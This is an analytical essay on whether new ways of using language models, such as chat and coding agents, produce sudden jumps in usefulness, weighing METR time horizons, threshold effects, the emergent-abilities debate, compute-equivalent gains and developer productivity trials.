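# Will a New Way of Using Language Models Bring a Sudden Jump? The "Hockey Stick" Model of AI Progress

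## The claim and the argument behind it

The "hockey stick" model of AI progress is the view that language models seem to improve slowly until a new way of using them arrives, and then suddenly become much more useful. It is named for the shape of the curve, which is nearly flat for a long stretch and then turns steeply upward. People who hold this view usually have two episodes in mind. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let anyone type a question to a model and read an answer in plain prose. Coding agents followed in 2025. These programs let a model read a software project, change its files and run the result with little supervision. On this view, a technology that specialists had watched improve for years became useful to many people in a short time in both cases, and the next new way of using it will do the same.

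Two expert programmers who took to coding agents early have given first-hand accounts of the coding episode. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, launched its agent Claude Code in February 2025. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Simon Willison (2026) recalls that he did not use it daily at first, because he had to correct it so often that it hardly sped him up. On 24 November Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the same agent then got most of his everyday problems right. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models had a similar effect on its own agent, Codex. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote in a passage that Willison (2026) reposted in February that, with some caveats, coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". These accounts are good evidence about what changed for programmers like Willison and Karpathy,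 but rather weak evidence about anybody else.

### What counts as a new way of using a model

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on web pages, books, code and dialogue to guess the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model absorbs grammar, facts and simple procedures as it gets better at guessing. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, billions of numbers that normally stay fixed once training ends. Further training on example dialogues makes it answer a question, when it might otherwise have continued the text with more questions. The chat window, the microphone and the permission to run a command are all part of the software that people write around the model, so one model can be used in quite different products.

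The hockey-stick claim concerns interaction modalities, which are ways for people and a model to exchange information and work, such as chat, voice or delegation. People often confuse these with data modalities, which are kinds of data such as text, image or sound. Voice is both. A model that accepts photographs has gained a data modality, but someone who uploads a photograph to a chat window and asks about it is still chatting. When someone types out a task and comes back an hour later to finished work, the exchange involves only text, but the person's part in the work has changed completely.

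People who list past leaps tend to include trained reasoning, a trend OpenAI began in September 2024 with a model called o1. Willison (2025) identifies the method as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Models trained this way work through a problem at length before they answer. But trained reasoning is not an interaction modality under this definition, because the user still types a question and reads a reply. Zhang and colleagues accordingly place reasoning in the model's "cognitive core" and treat the machinery for carrying out tasks separately. The term "addition" covers both cases. It means the release of an interaction modality, or of a faculty such as trained reasoning, that earlier widely used models lacked.

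Letting a model take in five hundred pages at once instead of fifty extends an ability it already had, so it's a stretch to call this longer memory an addition. Memory that persists between sessions does give the model a new faculty, because early chatbots began every conversation blank. Whether it is also a new interaction modality depends on how people use it. If they start leaving a project with the model for weeks, it probably is.

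The coding agent is the hardest case, because a sceptic can fairly call it the old text predictor with a loop around it. The model writes out an action, such as a command to run some tests. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's text, and the model then writes the next action, and so on until the job is done or the model gets stuck. The coding agent still counts as a new interaction modality, because the definition depends on what people do, and that has clearly changed. With chat, a programmer asked for code, pasted it into her project, ran it and pasted the error message back. With an agent, she describes the fault and reviews the repair.

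The model inside the agent has also changed somewhat. According to Zhang and colleagues' survey, early agents failed because of malformed commands and errors they never recovered from, and the training data for agents has since moved from question-and-answer pairs to whole sequences of states, actions and observations. The survey treats agents with a persistent workspace (files, logs, reusable procedures) as a separate era, though others might see them as the same modality with better tools.

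Disagreement over what counts as an addition could make the claim impossible to disprove. If its supporters can decide after a leap what qualified, they can always find an addition that came shortly before it.

### Capability and usefulness

Capability is what a model can do under test conditions, and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) measure it. Usefulness is the value people get from a model in practice, which shows up in time saved, adoption or revenue. A model can be very capable without being equally useful. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. He reported mostly negative feedback from users, and in *AI #197* he said he was still working mainly with Claude Opus 5.5. This is one newsletter's impression rather than a survey,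 but the complaint makes sense only if capability and usefulness differ.

Usefulness can also jump while capability improves smoothly. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) calls Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 incremental improvements on earlier models that happened to cross the threshold at which coding agents became reliable enough for daily use. Anyone who predicts a hockey stick therefore has to specify whether they mean capability or usefulness.

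Two measures of capability dominate the debate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes one of them, the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's researchers time people on a large set of tasks, run models on the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which a model's success falls to the chosen rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. The horizon had been doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review.

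*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) updated METR's evidence with tasks far longer and more open-ended than the old ones. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam likens it to an IQ score and repeats a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success.

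Naam objects that people treat these measures as a picture of real work. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's AI use to calculate the length of real task at which models succeed 80% of the time. The result is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an upward adjustment to the OpenAI figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on the ECI are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and a specialist in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference still leaves a gap of three or four times. Success at real tasks is a much closer measure of usefulness than a benchmark score, though it doesn't directly measure time saved or revenue earned.

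### The argument in four premises

Stated in full, the case for expecting a leap runs like this:

1. Jumps in usefulness followed past additions.
2. The additions caused those jumps.
3. Another addition is coming.
4. It will resemble the earlier ones in whatever made them cause jumps.

Therefore, when the next addition arrives, expect another jump.

Checking whether jumps followed past additions requires comparing users, revenue and test scores before and after every release, including the unsuccessful ones. Lists of turning points are not enough. *Agents Over Bubbles*, a summary of an argument by the analyst Ben Thompson, lists three: ChatGPT in November 2022; o1 in September 2024, which was more reliable because it reconsidered its reasoning before answering; and Opus 4.5 with coding agents in November 2025. Willison also counts three, but all within twelve months: coding agents; the models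 of mid-2026, such as Claude Fable 5, which will keep working towards any clearly defined goal if they have the right tools; and a sudden competence at 3D modelling and game design that autumn. He is undecided about whether Claude Fable 5.2 is a fourth.

The two lists share only one entry. Willison doesn't identify a new interaction modality in his mid-2026 and autumn entries, which mostly describe better models doing more inside the kind of agent he already used. A list of turning points also necessarily omits additions that changed little.

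Showing what caused a leap requires comparisons that change only the interface or only the model. The coding episode is a rough case of changing only the model, and it fits the claim poorly, because Claude Code had been available for nine months and the leap came when the model improved. Martin Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, credits the pairing of Opus 4.5 with the Claude Code "harness", the software around the model. He seems right to credit both, since an interface can be necessary for a leap without determining when it happens. The holidays may have helped too. Willison remembers that many people spent them tinkering with the new tools in December and were ready to use them for real work by January.

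The claim that another addition is coming is based on AI developers' plans and prototypes, and few people would dispute it if it doesn't include a date. Such an addition could be a model that keeps learning from its work after release.

The argument is most open to challenge where it assumes that the next addition will resemble the earlier ones. We can check how often similar additions brought jumps, but there are too few cases to give a reliable rate. We can also look at how the earlier additions helped. Chat let people make a request without phrasing it as a passage for the model to continue, and agents spared them the copying and pasting. The next addition would have to remove an obstacle that holds back a comparable amount of work, and anyone making the argument has to say what that obstacle is.

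Since the argument needs all four premises, modest doubts compound. Suppose someone gives each premise an 80% chance, on the assumption that the ones before it hold. The chance that all four hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. (This is not the chance of a jump. A jump could come by another road, such as a better model in an old interface.)

### The interface version

Some people who expect large gains think that, at least in the short run, design will contribute more to them than advances in the models. They describe current designs as skeuomorphic, meaning that a digital tool looks and works like the physical thing it replaces, as when a notes program looks like a paper notepad. In their view, chat is skeuomorphic because designers copied a conversation between two people, which was already familiar to them. Products that present the model as an employee or a teacher copy human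 roles in the same way.

Better designs can go unused for years even when they are technically possible. The mouse wheel needed no new science, but it became standard only in the 1990s, more than a decade after mice went on general sale. Its use became clear when someone watched people struggle to move around large spreadsheets. Google Docs offered only fixed-size pages until 2022. Similarly, existing language models may be useful for far more than chat has shown. The favourite example is code completion, in which a model finishes the line as the programmer types. It feels like an extension of the programmer's own ability, whereas a human assistant who did the same would seem rude.

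These examples are much better evidence that language models have unused value than that the value will arrive suddenly. The wheel took ten years, which is slow, and the same reasoning suggests that many of the best interfaces for language models are a decade or more away. The argument also includes a prediction that interfaces imitating dealings between people won't succeed. So far that prediction looks poor, because giving a task to a coding agent is about as close to instructing a colleague as software has come.

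Another comparison is with graphical interfaces. Early computer users fed in punched cards and deciphered the cards that came out, which was worth the effort for some calculations. Windows and a pointer reduced that effort so much that people began using computers for many tasks they would not have bothered with before. On this view, language models would be at least as big a step, because they take instructions in ordinary language, which ordinary software could not. The boldest version of the claim is that today's models would be enough for a new industrial revolution, even without further progress.

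The comparison is right that friction hides demand. But computers became vastly cheaper and faster in the decades between punched cards and windows, so the comparison can't show how much the interface did by itself. The examples of work that could be automated are weaker still. Stocking shelves needs robots, and toll booths were losing their staff before language models existed. Much office work may depend on a reliability and accountability that no interface supplies.

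The opposing view is that the trend already includes such jumps, because the curves that forecasters extend cover the arrival of chat, reasoning and agents. On this view, adding a jump for the next new way of using models counts the same thing twice. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz grants that the record of public models allowed a reading close to this, in which progress stepped up once, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He thinks that data on Anthropic's internal models has since ruled that reading out.

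## Five processes that draw a hockey stick

In business, a "hockey stick" is a plan that forecasts flat results for a year or two and then a steep climb. The phrase is slightly mocking, because when the climb doesn't come, managers tend to write a new plan that starts it a year later. Forecasts about language models can go wrong in the same way if they rely only on the shape of the curve. At least five processes produce that shape, and they lead to different forecasts.

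Suppose the best model has a 50% time horizon of one hour today, and the horizon has been doubling every four months. The table shows how long the horizon would be later under each process. The numbers are invented, but they show how much the forecasts differ.

| Process | What happens from today | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | Doubling every four months continues | 2.8 hours | 8 hours | 64 hours |
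| Level jump | The horizon quadruples at once, then doubles every four months as before | 11 hours | 32 hours | 256 hours |
| Slope change | There is no jump, but each doubling now takes three months | 4 hours | 16 hours | 256 hours |
| Threshold effect | Doubling every four months continues, and some task becomes worth delegating along the way | 2.8 hours | 8 hours | 64 hours |
| Faster than exponential | The next doubling takes four months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before | 2.9 hours | 10 hours | 415 hours |

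### A steady exponential

A quantity that doubles at a constant rate has no bend. If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every four months, it will be H₀ × 2^(t/4) after t months, and no date in that formula is special. People see a bend because an ordinary axis gives every hour the same height, so the last few doublings fill most of the chart. With a four-month doubling time, the curve always reaches a tenth of its final height about 13 months before the right-hand edge. The upturn therefore seems to come just before the end of the second year on a three-year chart, and just before the end of the fourth on a five-year chart. Some product will usually have come out around the apparent bend, but it will be a different product when the chart is longer.

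A logarithmic axis fixes this by giving every doubling the same height, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. If the points stay on that line before and after an addition is released, the addition did not change the trend. The forecast for next year is then another eightfold increase, whether or not a new way of interacting with models arrives.

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI at work, thinks this explains much of why AI progress seems dramatic. In a 2026 post in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he argues that people experience a steady doubling "as a series of shocks" because each equal stretch of time brings a larger change than the last. In the table's first row, the first year adds seven hours to the horizon and the second adds 56. If Mollick is right, the feeling that a leap has just happened is weak evidence of one, even when expert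 programmers have it.

### Level jumps and slope changes

A level jump is a one-off rise, after which growth goes on at the old rate. If progress before the jump follows the line y = a + bt, where b is the gain per year, then progress afterwards follows y = a + bt + J. The size of the jump is J divided by b, which gives the number of years of earlier progress that arrived at once. (When growth is exponential, y is the logarithm of the quantity, so we can count J and b in doublings.)

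This is the measure in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* by AI Impacts, a research group that studied past technologies for clues about how AI might develop. In its worked example, a technology at 600 units has been gaining two units a year, and five years later a new development takes it to 800. The rise of 200 units is worth 100 years of progress but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The trend line would have reached 610, so J is 190, and 190 divided by 2 is again 95. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports a real but much smaller case, a 2007 jump in the strength of chess programs worth a bit over five years of progress.

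In the table, the jump is two doublings and the old rate is three doublings a year, so the jump is worth eight months. Every later milestone arrives eight months early, but progress afterward is no faster than before. The next year brings the usual eightfold gain from a higher starting point, and the first jump is no reason to expect a second.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it equals ten years of progress and large if it equals a hundred. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists only ten events that robustly passed the hundred-year threshold. These thresholds suit ships and chess programs better than language models. At three doublings a year, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or roughly a billionfold increase. An addition could transform how people work and still fall far short of that, so it makes more sense here to measure jumps in months of progress.

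Two of the group's rules are useful for judging claims about AI products. If a measure stays flat for a long time and then catches up only to where the old trend would have put it, the group does not count the jump as a discontinuity, even if the chart looks like a hockey stick. The group also excludes measures that start from zero or track a single brand. On the day Apple releases a new version of its operating system, the number of people using that version shoots up, but the number of people using any operating system barely changes. Counting the users of a newly launched coding agent has the same problem. The share of programmers who use any language model would be a fairer measure.

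A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of growth. If it happens at time T, progress afterwards follows y = a + bT + c(t − T), where the new rate c is higher than the old rate b. In the table, b is three doublings a year and c is four. A slope change can easily matter more than a level jump in the long run, even if it looks less impressive at first. After six months, the level jump has reached 11 hours and the slope change only four. They are equal after two years, and after three the slope change is ahead by 4,096 hours to 2,048.

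When the first model released after an addition scores well above the old line, the score could reflect a jump, a steeper slope or a lucky result. As a rule of thumb, AI Impacts researchers keep the old trend after one surprising point and switch to a faster one only after two in a row. With more data, analysts can fit both a jump and a steeper slope to the same scores and see which matches them better, as Epoch AI has done for reasoning models. Both methods need scores from several later models on the same measure, which a forecaster predicting next year usually doesn't have yet.

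### Threshold effects

Steady improvement can produce the kind of threshold that Willison described. Suppose a programming task has 50 steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the job. The chance of completing the task is then p^50, which is 0.5% when p is 0.90, 60% when p is 0.99, and 95% when p is 0.999. The error rate falls tenfold each time, but a user sees the model go from almost never completing the task to usually completing it.

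Time saved changes just as abruptly. Suppose the task takes an hour by hand, checking the model's work takes 15 minutes, and a failure means starting again by hand. With p at 0.90, delegating takes about 75 minutes on average, which is longer than doing the task by hand. The average falls to 39 minutes with p at 0.99, and to 18 with p at 0.999.

The same formula connects threshold effects to the time horizon. A model with p at 0.99 has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and a model with p at 0.999 has an even chance of finishing one of about 693, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times longer. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains that if the error rate per step falls by a constant factor each year, the horizon rises exponentially, even though the error rate can never fall below zero. The same advance can therefore look like diminishing returns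 on a test of single steps, like exponential growth on METR's chart, and like a sudden leap to someone with a 50-step job.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes a similar calculation and suggests that long tasks may be the better guide to economic value. It assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects itself. Coding agents break the last assumption whenever they run tests and fix what failed. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, first proposed that agents face a constant risk of failure throughout a task, but later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk falls as the work proceeds. This means that agents do better on tasks beyond their 50% horizon than the constant-risk model predicts. Success therefore falls less steeply with task length than p^50 implies, so the threshold remains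 but is probably more gradual.

Mollick's favourite example is the digital camera. According to One Useful Thing's *Gradually, then Suddenly*, digital cameras were a niche product until their resolution roughly matched a typical Polaroid's, and within a couple of years they dominated the market. He saw a similar change on a smaller scale with language models. When he asked GPT-4 to turn data in an old PDF into charts, it produced nonsense. He later tried GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose results were both nearly flawless, and decided to use AI for such jobs from then on.

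Ease of use can also move a product past the threshold. GPT-4 had been able to write and run small programs for over a year when Claude gained a similar feature called artifacts. Mollick thought GPT-4's version had more functions, but he found Claude's faster and more pleasant to use, and that was enough to change how he worked.

He admits that thresholds in AI are harder to measure than camera resolution and are often a matter of "experience and vibes". That's a weakness, because anyone can announce a threshold after the fact. His remedy is an "impossibility list", a record of tasks that current models can almost do, which people retry with each new model. Such a list, together with a measure of general capability, is the right evidence for a threshold effect, which would appear as a sharp rise in success or adoption on particular tasks while general test scores rise no faster than usual.

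AI Impacts gives a theoretical argument that thresholds should rarely produce jumps in value, though it is unsure how well the evidence supports it. In its example, guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets pass 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend heavily to reach that speed, until the better gun cost nearly a hundred times as much. Bullet speed would jump, but value for money would hardly change. The argument applies best when everyone can see the threshold coming and the maker can charge for crossing it. It applies badly to a subscriber whose monthly fee stays the same when the model becomes able to do her accounts.

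A stronger reason for doubt is that tasks differ. Some have five steps and others 5,000, and people tolerate more errors in some than in others. As the error rate falls, tasks cross their thresholds at different times, so total usefulness can rise smoothly even though success on each task jumps. A jump across the whole economy would require many valuable tasks to cross at about the same time, presumably because the same obstacle was holding them all back. A forecast for next year therefore depends on how much work a slightly lower error rate would make feasible, since a task that has already gone from 0.5% success to 60% can't make another jump that large.

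### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about a version of this problem before coding agents existed. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion.

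Some ways of using a model were also emergent. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets the model to write out intermediate steps, beat ordinary prompting only in models with around 100 billion parameters. This is a useful precedent for the hockey-stick claim because anyone could have tried the technique on a small model and gained nothing.

Wei and colleagues also noted that many tests gave credit only for exactly right answers, which could make small, compounding improvements look like a sudden jump. They thought this was at best part of the explanation, since they also saw jumps on classification tasks.

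The following year, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the scoring rule was the main explanation for these jumps. Their reasoning is the same as in the 50-step example, with tokens in place of steps. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets an answer of L tokens exactly right with probability of about p^L, which stays low and then rises steeply as p increases. The expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p), which falls gradually. When they scored the same GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems both ways, the jump appeared under exact scoring and vanished when they counted wrong tokens. They also wrote many more test questions and found that small models that had seemed to score zero were doing slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, over 92% of the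 claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit for a multiple-choice question only if the model rated the correct option most likely.

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei replied that people often want the all-or-nothing score. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is no use to them. He accepted that a smoother measure would be very valuable if it could predict when the exact score would rise sharply, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the example of 4237 + 5487, where a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also noticed that Schaeffer and colleagues drew one of their smooth-looking charts with a logarithmic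 vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to nearly 100% looks small. Although a logarithmic axis removes the illusory bend in exponential growth, it can also hide a real jump in a percentage.

Later experiments have made the strong form of the mirage argument hard to defend. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training and found that performance on two exam-style benchmarks turned upward once the model's prediction error fell below a certain point. It still found the turn when it measured the probability the model gave the correct answer, which gives partial credit.

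Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that draws on both sides. They trained hundreds of small models that differed only in size and in the random numbers that set their starting point. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups: those that had learned to add numbers longer than any in their training data, and those that had failed. The chance of success mostly rose gradually with size. Researchers usually train only one model at each size, so they see a sudden jump when one model fails and the next succeeds. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous measure of error. In a follow-up with a small public language model, Zhao and colleagues reset its upper layers 80 times and trained it further each time. With one mix of training data, some copies learned the format of a multiple-choice exam and others scored near zero.

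Some later evidence weighs against real jumps. Sun and Wang analysed thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition with size on any of them, according to Berti and colleagues. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergence as contested.

All of this concerns what happens as models get larger, so it can't show what happens when people use the same model differently. But it helps with forecasting. Where Schaeffer and colleagues are right, it makes sense to track error rates and work out when the all-or-nothing score will rise sharply. If Zhao and colleagues' result holds for the largest models, a forecaster can at best give odds that the next one will have a certain skill. Wei's reply seems right about usefulness. A sudden rise in the number of programs that work is valuable to the people who need them, even if a finer measure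 would have made it predictable.

### Growth faster than exponential

In the last process, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so the curve bends upward even on a logarithmic axis. If the next doubling takes d months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time of its predecessor, infinitely many doublings fit into d/(1 − r) months. With d at four and r at 0.9, as in the table, that is 40 months. No real quantity can become infinite, so the doubling times must stop shrinking at this rate before then, but the formula still shows why small changes in r produce very different forecasts.

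*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) builds the two main reasons to expect such growth into its forecasts. The first is that AI systems may speed up the research that produces better AI systems. The second is that if AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, the time horizon must at some point become infinite, which never happens under steady exponential growth. The model also allows for limits on chips, energy and investment, which could slow the trend. Its December 2025 version put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its predecessor had, mostly because it modelled the automation of research differently. The forecast is not much of a guide to next year, since a modelling choice can move it that far.

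AI Impacts notes that this kind of feedback loop isn't strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last, although it could feel like one to people living through it. The group adds that feedback loops are common but rarely run fast enough or far enough to dominate.

Mollick believes the acceleration is already visible. He writes that METR's measure, a similar one from the UK's AI Security Institute and GDPval, in which professional judges compare AI output with the work of human experts, are all growing at a "better than exponential" rate. This is in some tension with his view that a steady doubling explains the shocks. In his example, AI goes from a couple of hours of work to sixteen or more within a few months of the winter of 2025. That is three doublings, which would take a year at four months each. But a slope change would also shorten the doubling time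 once. Evidence of faster-than-exponential growth would have to show the doubling time shortening repeatedly on the same measure.

That evidence takes time to appear. In the table, the accelerating horizon is 2.9 hours after six months and the steady one is 2.8, a difference that no current benchmark could reliably detect. Even after a year, the horizons are ten hours and eight hours. So someone who believes in this process should make much the same forecast for the coming year as someone who believes in a steady exponential, but a very different one for the year after.

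## How an interface can make the same model more useful

The hockey-stick argument works only if new ways of using models cause jumps in usefulness, rather than merely coincide with them. A new interface doesn't change the numbers inside the model, so the usual explanation is latent capability, which is ability that a trained model already has but that users can't draw on through the existing interface or training. For example, a model may write excellent database queries but be little help to a sales manager who has to describe every table to it by hand. If the software lets the model read the tables, the same model can save her an afternoon.

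### Unhobbling

In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called the release of latent capability "unhobbling" and treated it as a source of progress alongside computing power and better algorithms. He estimated that computing power and algorithms each contributed about half an order of magnitude a year, which together make a tenfold yearly gain in "effective compute". According to a reader's notes on the essay, he counted training on human feedback, chain of thought, tools, longer context, and scaffolding (software that organises a model's work into steps) as unhobbling.

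Aschenbrenner expected these gains to turn chatbots into agents, and agents into something like remote workers, by about 2027. *Situational Awareness Is the AI Acceleration Thesis in One Place* explains that such a worker would absorb context, work across several tools, and notice and recover from its own errors. An early objection was that models could already take in very long documents and this had helped less than expected, so the gap between chatbot and agent might be hard to close. For programmers like Willison, it closed within a year and a half. If Naam is right that models can reliably complete only short real tasks, the remote worker looks further off.

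A more lasting objection is that unhobbling can't simply be added to computing power, because ten times more training compute makes a model better at almost everything, while a calculator helps it with arithmetic. Aschenbrenner gave no yearly rate for unhobbling, and his readers disagree about how to count it. *Summary of Situational Awareness* includes it in the three to six orders of magnitude he expected over four years, while *Situational Awareness Is the AI Acceleration Thesis in One Place* adds it to them.

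Gains from larger models and from better ways of using them also depend on each other. Chain-of-thought prompting helped only large models, so the improvement needed both size and technique and can't be divided between them. A forecaster who counts the full gain under both computing power and unhobbling will overestimate progress.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to put such techniques on a common scale in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is how many times more training compute a model would need to improve as much without the technique. Suppose a model scores 60% on a test, and 70% when it can use a calculator. If it would need five times as much training compute to reach 70% without the calculator, the calculator's compute-equivalent gain on that test is five.

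Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running their own experiments. They looked for cases where a smaller model with some technique beat a larger model without it, which usually gives only a minimum for how much the technique helps. Toolformer, for example, was a fairly small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine, a translator and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. It showed no significant improvement on translation, even though it had the translator.

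Most of the techniques studied had a gain above five. The table gives some of the estimates. Strictly speaking, only the techniques that leave the parameters unchanged make the same model more useful.

| Technique | Changes the model's parameters? | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | No | Over 9 on many tests | About 10 times higher |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | No | From about 2 to over 26 | 5 to 50 times higher |
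| LATS, an agent that tries, tests and revises | No | Over 10 on a programming test | About 80 times higher |
| Toolformer | Yes | From none to over 20 | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT | Yes | From none on many tests to over 3,900 on following instructions | Unchanged |

At Aschenbrenner's combined rate of a tenfold gain each year, a fivefold gain is worth about eight months of progress, a ninefold gain about 11 months, and a 3,900-fold gain about three and a half years. These are large jumps when measured by J divided by b. But the 3,900-fold gain, from InstructGPT, applies only to following instructions, and it came from further training. The leap that people associate with the chat window was therefore due in good part to changes in the model.

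The LATS result comes closer to supporting the hockey-stick argument. GPT-3.5 running inside this agent beat GPT-4, a newer and larger model, when GPT-4 was used with basic prompting. But the agent cost much more to run because it explored many possible solutions to each problem, so some latent capability is available only to people willing to pay for it.

Gains from different techniques don't combine in any regular way either. Researchers trained a model on carefully cleaned scientific text, for a gain of over 67 in mathematics and about five in science and engineering. When they then had the model answer each question many times and submitted its most common answer, the gain rose to over 2,000 in mathematics but only to about six in science and engineering. Davidson and colleagues also found that chain of thought gave smaller gains in more recent models, so an estimate from one generation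 may not hold for the next.

Compute-equivalent gain is harder to apply to new interaction modalities. If a bare model can't do a task at all, no amount of extra training compute would make it match the improved system, so C′ doesn't exist. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues give no estimate for many agents, including one that used laboratory equipment to synthesise chemicals. The measure is therefore better suited to techniques that improve an existing use of a model than to those that make a new use possible.

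### An hour's work

Test scores also don't measure how much time anybody saves. In the threshold example, an hour-long task took 15 minutes to check, and a failure meant starting again by hand. If specifying the task takes another 10 minutes and p is now the chance that the model gets the whole task right, delegating takes 25 + 60(1 − p) minutes on average. The expected saving is therefore 60p − 25 minutes, which is positive only if p is above 25/60, or about 0.42.

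If the interface lets the model read the relevant files and run automatic tests, the person has less to explain and less to check. If specifying and checking then take a total of eight minutes, the saving becomes 60p − 8 minutes, and delegating saves time when p is above about 0.13.

| Chance that the model succeeds | Saving with the old interface | Saving with the new interface |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −19 minutes | −2 minutes |
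| 30% | −7 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 50% | 5 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 80% | 23 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 95% | 32 minutes | 49 minutes |

At a 50% success rate, the new interface raises the saving from five minutes to 22 with no change in the model. A model would have to succeed 78% of the time to save 22 minutes through the old interface. The new interface saves 17 minutes more than the old one in every row, but it changes people's behaviour most at around 30%, where delegating the task goes from wasting time to saving it. At 10% people would still do the task themselves, and at 95% they were already delegating it. An interface can therefore cause a jump, but only once the model is good enough, as apparently happened with Claude Code.

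Automatic tests can also raise the success rate. If they catch every failure and the model then makes a second, independent attempt, a 50% chance of success becomes 75%, and the saving rises to 37 minutes. In practice, models often repeat their mistakes and tests miss some of them, so the benefit is smaller.

The effect also depends on the person's skill, so the same tool can speed up a newcomer and slow down an expert. A specialist who needs only 30 minutes for the task would lose time with the old interface unless the model succeeded at least 83% of the time.

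### What happened when programmers used the tools

The best-known experiment on this question found that experts took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, and each was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the Claude models of the time.

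The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. That's a good reason to be careful with first-hand accounts of sudden improvements, even from experts like Willison and Karpathy.

Screen recordings showed that with AI the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. This fits the delegation example, since people who know a project so well can do the work quickly by hand and have a lot to explain. But the trial was small, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new or unfamiliar projects.

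METR (2026), which had run the trial, began another in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. It covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI now cut the time per task by an estimated 18% among the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by an estimated 4% among the newcomers. Both estimates are compatible with no effect.

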